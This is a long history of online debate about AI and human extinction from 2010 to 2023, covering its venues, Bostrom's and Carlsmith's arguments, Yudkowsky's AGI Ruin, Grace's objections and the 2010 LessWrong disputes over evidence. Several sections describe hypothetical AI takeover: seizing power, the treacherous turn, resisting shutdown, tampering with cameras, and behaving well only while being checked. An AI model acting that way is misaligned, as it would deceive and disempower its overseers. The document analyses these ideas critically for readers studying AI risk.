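# How the online debate over AI and human extinction changed, 2010 to 2023

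## Where the debate took place and the ideas it turned on

The debate over AI and human extinction concerns whether machines more capable than people could kill everyone or take permanent control of humanity's future. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote as early as 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Online debate about the risk as a practical problem developed in the 2000s around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in 2000. The nonprofit became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In 2010 the debate had little following outside a few blogs and forums, but by the end of 2023 governments had held an international summit on AI safety.

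The concerned believe that advanced AI poses a serious existential risk, while the sceptics doubt it for a wide variety of reasons. Throughout the debate, the two groups argued about the same half-dozen ideas, most of which had names by 2012.

### The basic ideas

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. An asteroid big enough to kill everyone is one example. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be terrible but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the term its usual academic meaning in a 2002 essay, used a slightly broader definition that included anything that would permanently and drastically reduce the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Under either definition, someone can expect humanity to survive AI and still consider AI an existential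 risk.

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. It would outdo the best physicists at physics and the best generals at strategy. Chess programs do not qualify because they beat people at chess but do nothing else, as a commenter pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), a thread on the general-interest forum MetaFilter.

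One account of how this might happen is the intelligence explosion, the idea that an AI able to improve itself could quickly become superintelligent. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed it in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines. If an AI takes a year to design its successor, and each successor needs half the time of the one before, an endless series of redesigns would fit within two years. If improvements instead get harder to find, so that each redesign takes twice as long as the last, ten of them would take 1,023 years. Much of the later dispute about how fast AI would improve was over which of these cases is closer to the truth.

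The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. For example, if a programmer reverses a chess engine's scoring, the engine will search just as deeply for moves that lose. It is less clear whether the thesis holds for a very complex mind. A commenter under the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Book Review* (2019) thought that a superintelligence might be more like a society of many parts than a single agent, and suggested that something like ethics might emerge if the parts had to learn to cooperate.

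Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give a capable agent reason to seek power and to stop people from switching it off. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field, traces it to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives*, which argued that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to preserve itself and acquire resources. For example, a program whose only task is to prove a hard theorem would finish sooner with more computers and would never finish if someone shut it down. So it has a reason to acquire computers and to stay on, though nobody gave it either goal.

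Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The first comment under Aaronson's post gives an everyday example, taken from a YouTube engineer's account. Engineers had tuned the site's recommendation system to maximise engagement and viewing time, and it began to promote conspiracy videos heavily. Few people liked these videos, but those who did watched a great deal. The system was succeeding at what it was tuned to do, but engagement and viewing time were poor proxies for anything people would have chosen.

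Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment from a 2003 paper, combines the orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence. In it, a superintelligence has one overriding goal, to make paperclips. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it need not abandon this goal as silly, however intelligent it is. If instrumental convergence is right, it has reason to gather matter and energy and to stop people from interfering. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories, and humanity dies as a by-product. Aaronson quotes Yudkowsky's summary that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else."

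The example would work equally well with any other worthless goal in place of paperclips, and it does not depend on anyone building such a factory. Readers still disagreed about how literally to take it. The commenter with the YouTube story thought it was an excellent metaphor for software already in use, but was sure that no machine would ever grind people up for the iron in their blood.

### Chronology

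**2010 to 2013.** Yudkowsky had opened LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning, in early 2009. In June 2010 the charity evaluator GiveWell discussed SIAI as a possible recipient of donations, which began a long dispute over evidence. In May 2012 GiveWell's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, published his critique of SIAI, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk publicly warned about AI that year, and Bill Gates did so in January 2015. An open letter that same month called for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015.

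From 2015 to 2019, AI researchers replied, most of them dismissively. Andrew Ng did so in 2015, Oren Etzioni in 2016, and Yann LeCun, with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in 2019. Elon Musk and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg argued about the subject in 2017.

In March 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors presented *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the harms of large language models (AI systems trained to predict text). From then on, people increasingly argued over whether talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

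OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Later that March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most advanced AI systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of experts and public figures, that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration.

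### The venues

LessWrong was the main meeting place for people worried about AI and human extinction. *Timeline of the rationality community* reproduces a launch note in which the site's founders were waiting to see how threading and voting would affect the tone of comments. At first, they also kept out the subject that would later dominate the site. According to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*, Yudkowsky barred discussion of the singularity and artificial general intelligence until the end of April 2009 so that the new blog would not come to be about nothing else.

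Less Wrong ran on software from Reddit. Yudkowsky's *About Less Wrong* (2009) explains the rules. Readers voted posts and comments up or down, and the votes added up to the author's "karma". An author needed 20 points to publish on the main site. The site collapsed comments that fell to minus three, and most readers never saw them. A vote on a main-site post was worth ten points and a vote on a comment only one, so the quickest way to gain standing was to write essays that other members liked. Some of the posts on AI risk ran to more than 20 pages.

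These rules rewarded careful writing, but they also made it harder for outsiders to take part if members disliked their opinions. Yudkowsky advised people whose comments were repeatedly voted down to change their approach or go elsewhere. Yet a critic who wrote in the site's own manner could get a full hearing. Karnofsky showed his 2012 critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, to SIAI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, before posting it, and included Muehlhauser's admission that many of the complaints were correct. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky then replied in the comments. They were so frank about the organisation's past management that one reader asked whether they were allowed to say such things on the public internet.

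LessWrong's traffic peaked between 2011 and 2013, at more than 15,000 page views a day, and was lowest in 2016 and 2017, according to the site's *History of Less Wrong*. A team under Oliver Habryka relaunched the site on new software in 2017, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*. On the new site, votes from members with more karma count for more, and moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before it appears. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of the forum, argues that this design encourages members to read one another charitably and reason in probabilities. The design also gives established members more say over what everyone else reads. In the site's 2023 survey, which 558 people answered, the median age was 29, about nine in ten respondents were male at birth, and more than half worked in computing.

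GiveWell's readers were instead asking where a donor's money should go. The comments under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) appear in chronological order, and the exchange is slow and courteous. Most of it took place over two months, but in January 2012 a reader returned to ask Karnofsky whether he still held the same position, and he did. GiveWell also interviewed SIAI's staff and published the notes with the staff's corrections, as in Karnofsky (2011). Donors have to compare charities, so the discussion kept returning to what SIAI could do with the money, and arguments that the danger was real did not settle that question.

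Hacker News, a link-sharing forum popular with programmers, moved much faster. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) describes how its code raised a story's votes to a power below one, then divided the result by the story's age raised to the power 1.8. Doubling the age term cut a story's score by a factor of about three and a half. The code also multiplied the scores of posts without a link by 0.4, which favoured articles from elsewhere over essays written for the forum. Hacker News states in its FAQ that karma does not lift a member's posts, the reverse of LessWrong's later policy. It also states that software demotes "overheated discussions", which puts any subject that starts quarrels at a disadvantage.

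Discussion on Reddit was split among many forums, each with its own moderators and standards for comments. Gates gave his 2015 warning on Reddit, in a public question-and-answer session. Machine learning researchers had their own forum there, and they and LessWrong's members often failed to address each other's arguments. A commenter on the LessWrong post *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), who read both sites, described a mostly unresolved disconnect between the two communities.

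Twitter capped messages at 140 characters until late 2017 and at 280 for most users after that, which suited warnings and put-downs better than detailed arguments. When Zuckerberg criticised doomsday talk in a Facebook broadcast in July 2017, Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited, and the press reported both remarks. Facebook comments could be longer. In a 2019 thread there, LeCun argued about instrumental convergence with Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers, all under their own names, and a LessWrong member copied the exchange to the forum.

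Personal blogs took over some of LessWrong's traffic. From about 2013 prominent members left to write on sites where, according to LessWrong's history, they could develop "their own voice". The best known became *Slate Star Codex*, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. A blog's owner sets the subject and tone, but the people discussed can reply in the comments. The journalist Tom Chivers, for example, wrote the second comment under Aaronson's review of Chivers's book. Sceptics had blogs as well. In 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski used his site, Idle Words, to publish a talk he had given in Zagreb. He borrowed Bostrom's title, *Superintelligence*, and added the subtitle "The Idea That Eats Smart People". The mood could be lighter on general-interest forums. In the 2014 MetaFilter thread, one commenter expected the machines to kill everyone and added that people were "mostly horrible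 and deserve it".

Newspaper and magazine columns reached the most people but gave each writer the least room. Editors chose whom to publish, so names and credentials mattered more than they did on forums where many people used pseudonyms. Hawking made his 2014 warning in *The Independent* with three other scientists, and Yudkowsky made his best-known appeal to the general public in *Time* in March 2023. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that leaders and experts took a larger part in news coverage after ChatGPT's release. Extinction was still a minority subject in the Swedish press. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that most of the Swedish articles on AI it examined made no core argument about risk, and that articles about long-term risk increased less than those about short-term risk.

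### How thin the record is

Much of the evidence about this debate comes from well-known texts. People remember the posts that others linked to, and chronologies also favor prominent texts. For the years since 2000, *Timeline of AI safety* is meant to cover relatively notable commentary. Such texts are good evidence of who made an argument and when, but poor evidence of how many people agreed with it or what the far larger number of readers who never posted thought of it.

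Counts of posts would help, but only one detailed count of forum posts has been found so far. *From Paperclips to Bombs* covers 901 posts and 12,768 comments on a single site between 30 November 2021 and 30 November 2023, and it includes only posts under two subject tags. LessWrong's own team made a rougher tally, which starts in 2021. No similar counts have been found to compare with the famous texts from the forum years, the celebrity warnings and the researchers' replies, or for Reddit, Hacker News, Facebook and Twitter in any part of the period.

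Some of the record is also missing. Bloggers at The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and society, once quarreled with another writer over the singularity. The writer changed his post without saying so and later deleted it. The post survives only because his opponents had kept a copy.

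## The case that AI could end humanity, and how its supporters restated it

From 2008 on, people who argued that AI could end humanity started from much the same idea, that a machine better than people at planning and invention would be very powerful, and that people might not be able to stop it if it had the wrong goal. Over the next fifteen years they changed their account of how the machine would gain its power, where the wrong goal would come from and how likely the disaster was.

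### A sudden lead, 2008 to 2014

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over the first version in late 2008, in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. MIRI later collected the posts in a free book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their slang for an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the case its fullest form in 2014. In outline, it runs as follows:

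1. People will eventually build an AI that is good enough at designing AI to improve itself.
2. An intelligence explosion will take it from roughly human ability to superintelligence in months or less.
3. This jump will put it so far ahead of every rival that it can take control of the world.
4. Its goal will leave out much of what people value, because human values are complicated and nobody knows how to specify them.
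5. Instrumental convergence will give it reason to seize power.

Conclusion: unless someone solves the alignment problem first, building such an AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe.

Hanson disputed the second and third premises. He imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most of the world's industries, and asked what would persuade an investor to believe in it. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who deliberately built tools to help build better tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

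Yudkowsky replied that the outcome depended on how directly a competitor's output improved its own ability. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. An AI that rewrote its own code would improve itself much more directly than a team of people with better software.

Hanson and Yudkowsky met in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky described his scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team finds a few deep insights and builds an AI able to reprogram itself. Hanson replied that the Industrial Revolution gave Edinburgh an early advantage, but Edinburgh did not take over the world, because it needed trading partners and other places could copy it. Yudkowsky said that AI projects borrowed little from one another and were more like separate species than trading economies. They disagreed about how likely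 the basement scenario was, but Hanson still called it a small chance that somebody ought to be working on.

Adamczewski (2019) explains in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* that much of Bostrom's argument depends on the jump in ability being sudden. Without a sudden jump, no single system would get far enough ahead to take over, and people could correct bad goals by trial and error. The jump also supports what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. If ability rose gradually, weaker systems would presumably try this first and fail, which would warn people.

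Bostrom's evidence for a sudden jump was that a roughly constant design effort had doubled computing capacity every 18 months. He argued that the doublings would come faster once machines added their own effort. The philosopher David Thorstad replied in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the effort had not been constant. According to Riley Harris's summary of the paper, the chip industry kept up its pace between 1971 and 2014 only by spending vastly more on research, and by one estimate the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. A reader of the summary objected that standard models of economic growth predict acceleration even with steeply diminishing returns, provided AI can replace most human labour. Thorstad agreed that diminishing returns did not rule out an intelligence explosion, but said nobody had given strong enough evidence to expect one. By then, many supporters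 of the case had stopped relying on the idea of a sudden jump.

### Trained systems, 2018 to 2022

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts were among the first to make the case without assuming a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In Adamczewski's account, they argued that misaligned AI could push human values aside even if progress was gradual, once AI systems were used throughout the economy. In the scenario Christiano described in 2019, people might still own everything on paper but find it harder and harder to get the results they wanted. Adamczewski thought Christiano and Grace had not settled whether this would count as an existential risk.

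Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote the most systematic statement of the second version. Joseph Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on AI risk. He set out six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outdo the best people at tasks such as science and strategy, make plans to reach objectives, and understand what they would gain from power over people.
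2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

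Conclusion: there is a substantial risk that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

In Carlsmith's version, the argument no longer needs a rapid rise in AI ability, although one would still make things worse. It doesn't need a single AI to dominate the world either, since many systems could take power between them. Carlsmith also avoided treating AI systems as "utility maximisers", machines that always choose whatever scores highest on one fixed measure. He replaced these assumptions with claims that people would want powerful AI systems, use them despite the danger and fail to correct the damage in time.

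Supporters also changed their explanation of how an AI would get the wrong goal. In the first version, the makers try to specify what they want and leave something out. But developers of modern AI adjust a neural network repeatedly until its behaviour scores well on some measure, rather than writing a goal into it, and several different goals can produce the same good behaviour. If a developer trains a program on mazes in which the exit is always in the top right-hand corner, the program may learn to find exits or it may learn to go to that corner, and its scores will be the same either way until someone moves the exit.

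Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, compared this with evolution. Natural selection favoured the humans who left the most descendants, but humans did not come to care about that above all else, and they invented contraception once they had the technology. Some supporters moved the problem from specifying goals to training AI to have them. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, still located it in giving machines fixed objectives that people cannot state completely and correctly.

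Supporters mostly dropped premises that someone had criticised, but they changed their account of goals to fit the technology. According to Richard Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), by January 2019 Hanson and Christiano had disputed the sudden jump, and the researchers Eric Drexler and Rohin Shah had disputed the relevance of utility maximisation. Carlsmith wrote that he wanted to take both such objections and the rise of machine learning into account.

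Supporters revised the argument only after much already depended on it. Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher who supported work on AI safety, complained in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, that the early arguments had received too little scrutiny, given that millions of dollars and many careers rested on them.

Carlsmith did not accept that the argument had really shifted, because he thought its main point had always been that powerful agents with the wrong objectives might have reason to disempower people. That idea runs through both versions. But the sudden jump had also been Bostrom's reason for thinking catastrophe likely, so anyone who stopped relying on it needed either a new reason to think so or a lower estimate of the probability. Some people had never thought the jump likely. One reader of Adamczewski's essay had the impression that many who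 worried about a jump put the chance of one below 50% but still considered it worth preparing for.

### Five per cent and near-certainty

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, then multiplied them.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
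| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous, attractive ones | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5% and warned readers not to rely on it. His low-end and high-end figures gave products of about 1% and about 40%. He also noted that most of his friends and colleagues already worried about AI, which could have influenced his judgement. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Moderate changes are enough to produce an estimate that high. For example, raising both of the 40% figures to 60% would make the product 11.6%.

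Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* on LessWrong the following month. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of problems people can. He wrote that an AGI powerful enough to matter, if built with existing techniques, would almost certainly kill everyone. He would have settled for an AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought the problem was solvable in principle, and guessed that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months.

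Carlsmith's estimate includes a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build the relevant systems by 2070, whereas Yudkowsky was writing about what happens once somebody builds them. If we assume they can be built by then, Carlsmith's five other premises give about 8%. Those five would have to average 99% for the result to reach 95%.

Their framing also widened the gap between their answers. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, so each added premise lowered his estimate of the risk. Yudkowsky listed things that must go right for people to survive, so each added item made catastrophe look more likely. If survival needed six independent safeguards and each had an 80% chance of working, the chance of survival would be only 26%. Carlsmith knew that splitting an argument into many steps can make its conclusion look too unlikely, so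 he restated his own in three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this check proved little, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

They disagreed more fundamentally about whether people could learn from smaller failures. Carlsmith expected a good number of "warning shots", such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, before anything caused a trillion dollars of damage. He pointed out that nuclear accidents had led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and that people had largely chosen not to clone humans. He was still pessimistic about international cooperation.

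Yudkowsky thought such lessons would not carry over. People can test weak systems as often as they like, but some problems, such as an AI deceiving its operators, may appear only in systems strong enough to be lethal. He called the first use of such a system the "first critical try" and thought that if it failed, nobody would survive to try again. He also thought waiting would not help for long, because within two years of one group being able to destroy the world, he expected five more to be able to do so. As in the first version of the argument, he expected AI's abilities to rise rapidly. He cited the program AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of the game of Go after about a day of playing against itself.

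*AGI Ruin* seriously challenges any plan that depends on testing weak systems and trusting strong ones to behave the same way. It is less convincing as grounds for near-certainty that AI will end humanity. Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution, which he called "our one data point" for the claim that a system's goals diverge from those it was trained for as it grows more capable. Carlsmith's percentages were guesses too, but readers could see which guess mattered most and replace it with their own.

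### Grace's gaps and the replies

Grace (2022) took the risk seriously but thought the usual argument for it was incomplete. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, she reduced that argument to three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and the systems will be able to take control of the future. She then looked for gaps in each.

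Her first concern was that "pursuing a goal" can mean very different things. A thermostat does it in a weak sense. A machine that built a mining empire to pay for keeping one room at 68 degrees would do it in an extreme sense. Only a system near that extreme has reason to seize everything it can, and it is not obvious that customers would want one. She observed that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

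Grace also questioned whether slightly wrong goals would be disastrous. Yudkowsky had argued in 2009 that omitting a single component of human values, such as boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compared this to leaving the nose off a face, which a child drawing from memory might do but an AI trained on photographs almost never does. If AI systems learned human values as well as they had learned faces, the remaining errors might be harmless.

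On the third step, she doubted that intelligence alone brings much power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, because people have shared and stored up knowledge over generations. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century. An AI somewhat smarter than any person should therefore not be able to outdo a whole society.

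Finally, Grace rewrote the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals that differ from those of people in general, and they can do far more than any individual, but few people expect them to end the world. So the original argument must depend on some further difference between AI and corporations, which its supporters ought to state. She concluded that worrying about AI was reasonable but saw no reason to think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

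That October, the alignment researchers Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered her point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They argued that the difficulty of the task matters more than the type of agent. A system can drive a car safely without inventing strange new methods. But a system that reliably achieves something all of humanity currently cannot must have found a new method, and many such methods involve acquiring resources or manipulating people.

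Their reply on faces was more damaging to Grace's case. An AI can generate a typical face by copying examples, but it must go beyond them to outperform humans. When researchers search for the image that a face-recognition program scores highest, the result does not look like a face. Similarly, an AI trained to produce results that people approve of might learn to tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine when it is not. Its goal would be nearly right in ordinary situations but disastrous in others.

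Their argument about power was weaker. They granted that a single, slightly superhuman AI might not be dangerous, but argued that companies would keep building stronger ones until some could overpower humanity. They added that corporations cannot grow more capable in the same way, because the people in them coordinate imperfectly. A reader objected that humanity's defences would also improve, partly with help from other AI systems, and one author agreed that their reply had not dealt with this well.

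Jenner and Treutlein also defended a narrower claim than the one Grace had doubted. They argued that catastrophe would probably happen eventually if AI advanced without major progress in alignment, and left open how likely that progress was. Many of the remaining disagreements were about quantities that neither side had measured, such as how fast AI's abilities would grow and how closely its values would need to match human values.

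### The short version of 2023

After the release of ChatGPT, supporters needed a case that they could put to the public in a few sentences. The one they used most had little of this machinery:

1. Companies are racing to build AI systems that are smarter than people and pursue goals of their own.
2. Nobody has a reliable way to make sure that those goals are compatible with humanity's.
3. Many leading AI scientists think that the result could be human extinction.

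Conclusion: reducing the risk should be a global priority.

The third premise and the conclusion reflect the one-sentence statement of May 2023. The first two premises closely follow a summary that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who signed the statement, called the "compelling basic case" in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024).

The short version leaves out self-improvement, the sudden lead, the step-by-step account of how AI would take power, and any claim that catastrophe is likely. It relies heavily on expert worry, which was not among Carlsmith's six premises. These changes did not answer Grace's objections, but they suited a new audience and allowed people who disagreed about how the disaster would happen to sign the same sentence. Doubters who asked about the mechanism got no answer from it, only a reason to trust the people who were worried.

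More detailed versions of the argument still circulated. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reworked Carlsmith's premises and listed separately the claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, which would help them behave well only while developers are checking. The most pessimistic writers also still expected AI to gain a sudden lead. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a condensed companion to Yudkowsky's list, begins with the claim that AI able to do science at a human level would vastly surpass people immediately or very quickly.

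### Ten arguments by 2024

In 2024 AI Impacts published a list of ten arguments that AI poses an existential risk. The first, "competent non-aligned agents", is essentially the case that Bostrom and Carlsmith made. AI Impacts named Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Christiano and Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra among those who had discussed it favourably. The "second species" argument reaches a similar conclusion by analogy: humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so a more able AI would dominate humans.

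Several of the other arguments don't require AI to rebel. People might lose control because they hand more and more decisions to AI, which decides better than they do, or because AI changes the world too fast for anyone to steer it. AI might help someone develop a catastrophic weapon. Competition might force everyone into choices that nobody wants. In the argument from "human non-alignment", AI does exactly what its owners ask, and the owners use their new power to create a future that most other people would consider terrible.

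The last three are more general. Developers do not understand how their systems work inside, changes as large as those AI may bring tend to carry large risks, and many experts are worried.

Adamczewski had already found some of these arguments in use in 2019, including misuse, war and harmful competition. He thought they were less developed than Bostrom's and that the dangers they described were rarely existential. AI Impacts included a similar objection to the argument from human non-alignment, which applies to anything that gives people more power. It also cautioned that the ten arguments often rely on the same evidence or describe different parts of the same scenario, so they are not ten independent reasons for concern.

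Supporters had so many arguments that a critic could refute the intelligence explosion without undermining their conclusion. But people who shared that conclusion could want incompatible things. For example, a method for making AI obey its owner perfectly would largely answer the first argument on the list, but it would make human non-alignment more dangerous.

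## The objection that an argument is not evidence

When people first made this case online, nobody had built the machines it was about, so they had to reason from more general facts. Some readers found no obvious mistake in the reasoning but still thought it was too little to act on. They disagreed with the people making the case about what kind of evidence, and how much of it, a claim needs before it is accepted.

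### The LessWrong threads of 2010

In August 2010 Alexander Kruel, a German who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, asked the forum whether he should believe what SIAI claimed. He said he might lack the education to judge. He could follow much of the reasoning but could not find the data behind the probabilities. Each estimate seemed to rest on other estimates, and the whole looked to him like a "castle in the air". He saw no peer review or third-party examination, yet people were giving SIAI a lot of money. He also wondered why others who had thought about superhuman AI, among them Hanson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, seemed so much less alarmed than Yudkowsky.

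The post drew 633 comments. Kruel was a donor, but several commenters thought he hadn't done the reading. Yudkowsky was busy preparing for a conference and asked others to collect the links. When Kruel complained that a case scattered over thousands of posts and comments was not transparent, one supporter replied that he seemed to want a brochure. Kruel wanted one document that set out the premises, the estimates and the method of combining them, and that cited people outside SIAI.

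Telling people to read the archive was reasonable if they wanted to join the discussion, but it was a poor answer to a donor. Luke Muehlhauser, who became SIAI's director in November 2011, later admitted this in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He wrote that until September 2011, anyone looking for the basics in plain language had to choose between an academic book chapter and a series of posts more than a million words long.

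Other commenters thought Kruel was asking for the wrong kind of evidence. One asked who would be insane enough to run an experiment that might destroy the world. This commenter also counted sound reasoning from known facts as evidence. For example, brains are made of ordinary matter, and no known law of physics makes human intelligence the maximum, so a smarter machine should be possible even though nobody has seen one. Kruel asked how it followed that such a machine could improve itself explosively. It doesn't follow, because the argument from physics supports only the claim that superhuman AI is possible, not any claim about how fast it would arrive or what it would do.

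Kruel also asked how SIAI's warning differed from the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. A commenter answered that particles collide naturally at far higher energies, so physicists had a record to consult. The risk from asteroids was even easier to assess, because they move predictably and the Moon's craters show how often they have hit. No one had engineered a mind with access to its own code, so there was no record of danger or safety. The commenter added that calculations as solid as those for asteroids would become possible only when it was too late.

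This explained why the data were missing, but not how worried anyone should be without them. Another reader thought SIAI's short introduction to the subject showed only that badly built machines could be dangerous if they somehow became powerful. The reader pointed out that a badly built dam can be dangerous too, but that this doesn't show how likely it is to burst.

A member called multifoliaterose then made Kruel's demand more precise. He objected to what he took to be SIAI's claim that working on AI was the best way for an organisation like it to prevent a global catastrophe. He wrote that any argument for this had to compare, in numbers, the effects of working on AI with those of working on other existential risks, and SIAI had published no such comparison. He did not think the intelligence of SIAI's staff could substitute for one. His example was Alexander Grothendieck, who was among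 the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century but whose ideas about saving humanity multifoliaterose considered greatly misguided.

One reply was that nobody could do such an analysis for a future technology, since anyone who knew exactly which obstacles remained would be close to building it. Another was that so few people worked on AI risk that extra money might do the most good there even if other risks were larger. This second reply did make a comparison, but without numbers. In 2014 multifoliaterose added a note to his post saying that the organisation had changed substantially and his criticisms no longer applied to it.

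### Putting a price on the risk

One commenter did offer Kruel some numbers, assuming a 1% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a century and that spending $10 million a year would cut that risk by a tenth, mainly by making people more careful. The spending would total $1 billion over the century, and the risk would fall by 0.1 percentage points, from 1% to 0.9%. With about 7 billion people alive in 2010, that would save 7 million expected lives (the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability), at about $143 each.

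The commenter wrote that it would save a million lives at $1,000 each, roughly what the most efficient conventional charities achieved. This error made SIAI look less effective, since the commenter's own assumptions give a price one-seventh as high. But the error matters much less than the two assumptions, which were both invented, because the result changes in proportion to each.

| Risk over the century | Share of the risk removed | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
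|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 70 million | $14 |
| 1% | 10% | 7 million | $143 |
| 1% | 1% | 700,000 | $1,429 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 70,000 | $14,286 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 700 | $1.4 million |

If the risk is 1%, the billion dollars has to remove only about one seventieth of it to match a charity that saves a life for $1,000. If the risk is 0.01%, even removing all of it would cost $1,429 per life saved, more than the charity spends. The spending could also increase the risk and so cause deaths. Karnofsky argued in 2012 that SIAI would probably have no effect on the risk, but that any effect it did have would be to increase it.

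Kruel replied that he could not just make up a 1% chance. The commenter answered that Kruel had to start from some probability of his own, and that people who refuse to pick one usually end up acting as if it were zero, which is also a guess. Kruel said this was the kind of explanation he had been missing. It is a good answer to anyone who thinks that ignoring the risk is neutral, but it added no support for the 1% figure.

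Another reader objected that the sum left out everyone who would be born later if humanity survived. Including them makes the result enormous and leads to a problem that Yudkowsky had named Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying. But someone who multiplies the tiny chance that he is telling the truth by the number of victims may conclude that they should pay. If they don't, the stranger can name a larger number.

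The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose 10 million billion people could live in the future. Spending a billion dollars to reduce the risk of extinction by one part in a billion would then save 10 million expected lives, at $100 each. This is less than the commenter's original price, even though the reduction in risk is a million times smaller. When the stakes are that large, almost any probability will justify the spending, so a donor has little reason to ask for evidence.

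SIAI's supporters often told Karnofsky that its goal was worth funding even if the probability of success was tiny. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he called this a form of Pascal's mugging. He had argued earlier that donors should distrust a very high estimate of a charity's value when little evidence supports it, because the estimate is more likely to be mistaken than correct. He also noted that the most prominent people at SIAI, including Yudkowsky, rejected the argument from tiny probabilities. Muehlhauser replied that SIAI claimed the probability was not tiny.

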